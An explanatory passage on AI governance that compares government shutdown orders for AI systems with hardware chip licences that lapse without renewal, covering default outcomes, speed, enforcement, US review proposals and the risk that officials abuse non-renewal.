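### Orders and expiry compared

A shutdown order and an expired licence can have the same result, but they differ in what happens when officials do nothing.

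| | Order under the Lieu bill | Chip licence without renewal |
|---|---|---|
| If officials do nothing | The system keeps running | The chip stops |
| Reason to act | An incident has occurred | The issuer is not satisfied, or does not respond |
| Speed | As soon as practicable | When the current and reserve licences run out |
| What stops | The named company's system, in whole or part | All work on the affected chips |
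| If the company resists | Fines and court action | The chip stays off unless the owner breaks the lock |

An order is therefore better suited to a visible incident, provided the company obeys, and expiry to a hidden training run or a government that cannot decide. A regulator would probably want both.

Other American proposals would let work continue if officials missed a deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026. The bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to review a powerful model before release, and the developer could release the model if the government did not finish in time. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary review of up to 30 days and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. The Center for American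 Progress, a left-leaning think tank, nevertheless calls his framework a de facto licensing regime.

Expiry also makes abuse harder to challenge. An order to stop computing has a date, an author and a stated reason, so a company can take it to court. An official who wants to punish a company through its licence can leave the renewal application unanswered, and the company may not know whether it faces a refusal, a backlog or a technical fault. A licensing law could require a written decision with reasons before the old licence ran out, but it would also need a rule for when the official ignores that requirement. Automatic renewal would protect the company, but computing would then no longer stop by default when the official fails to act.
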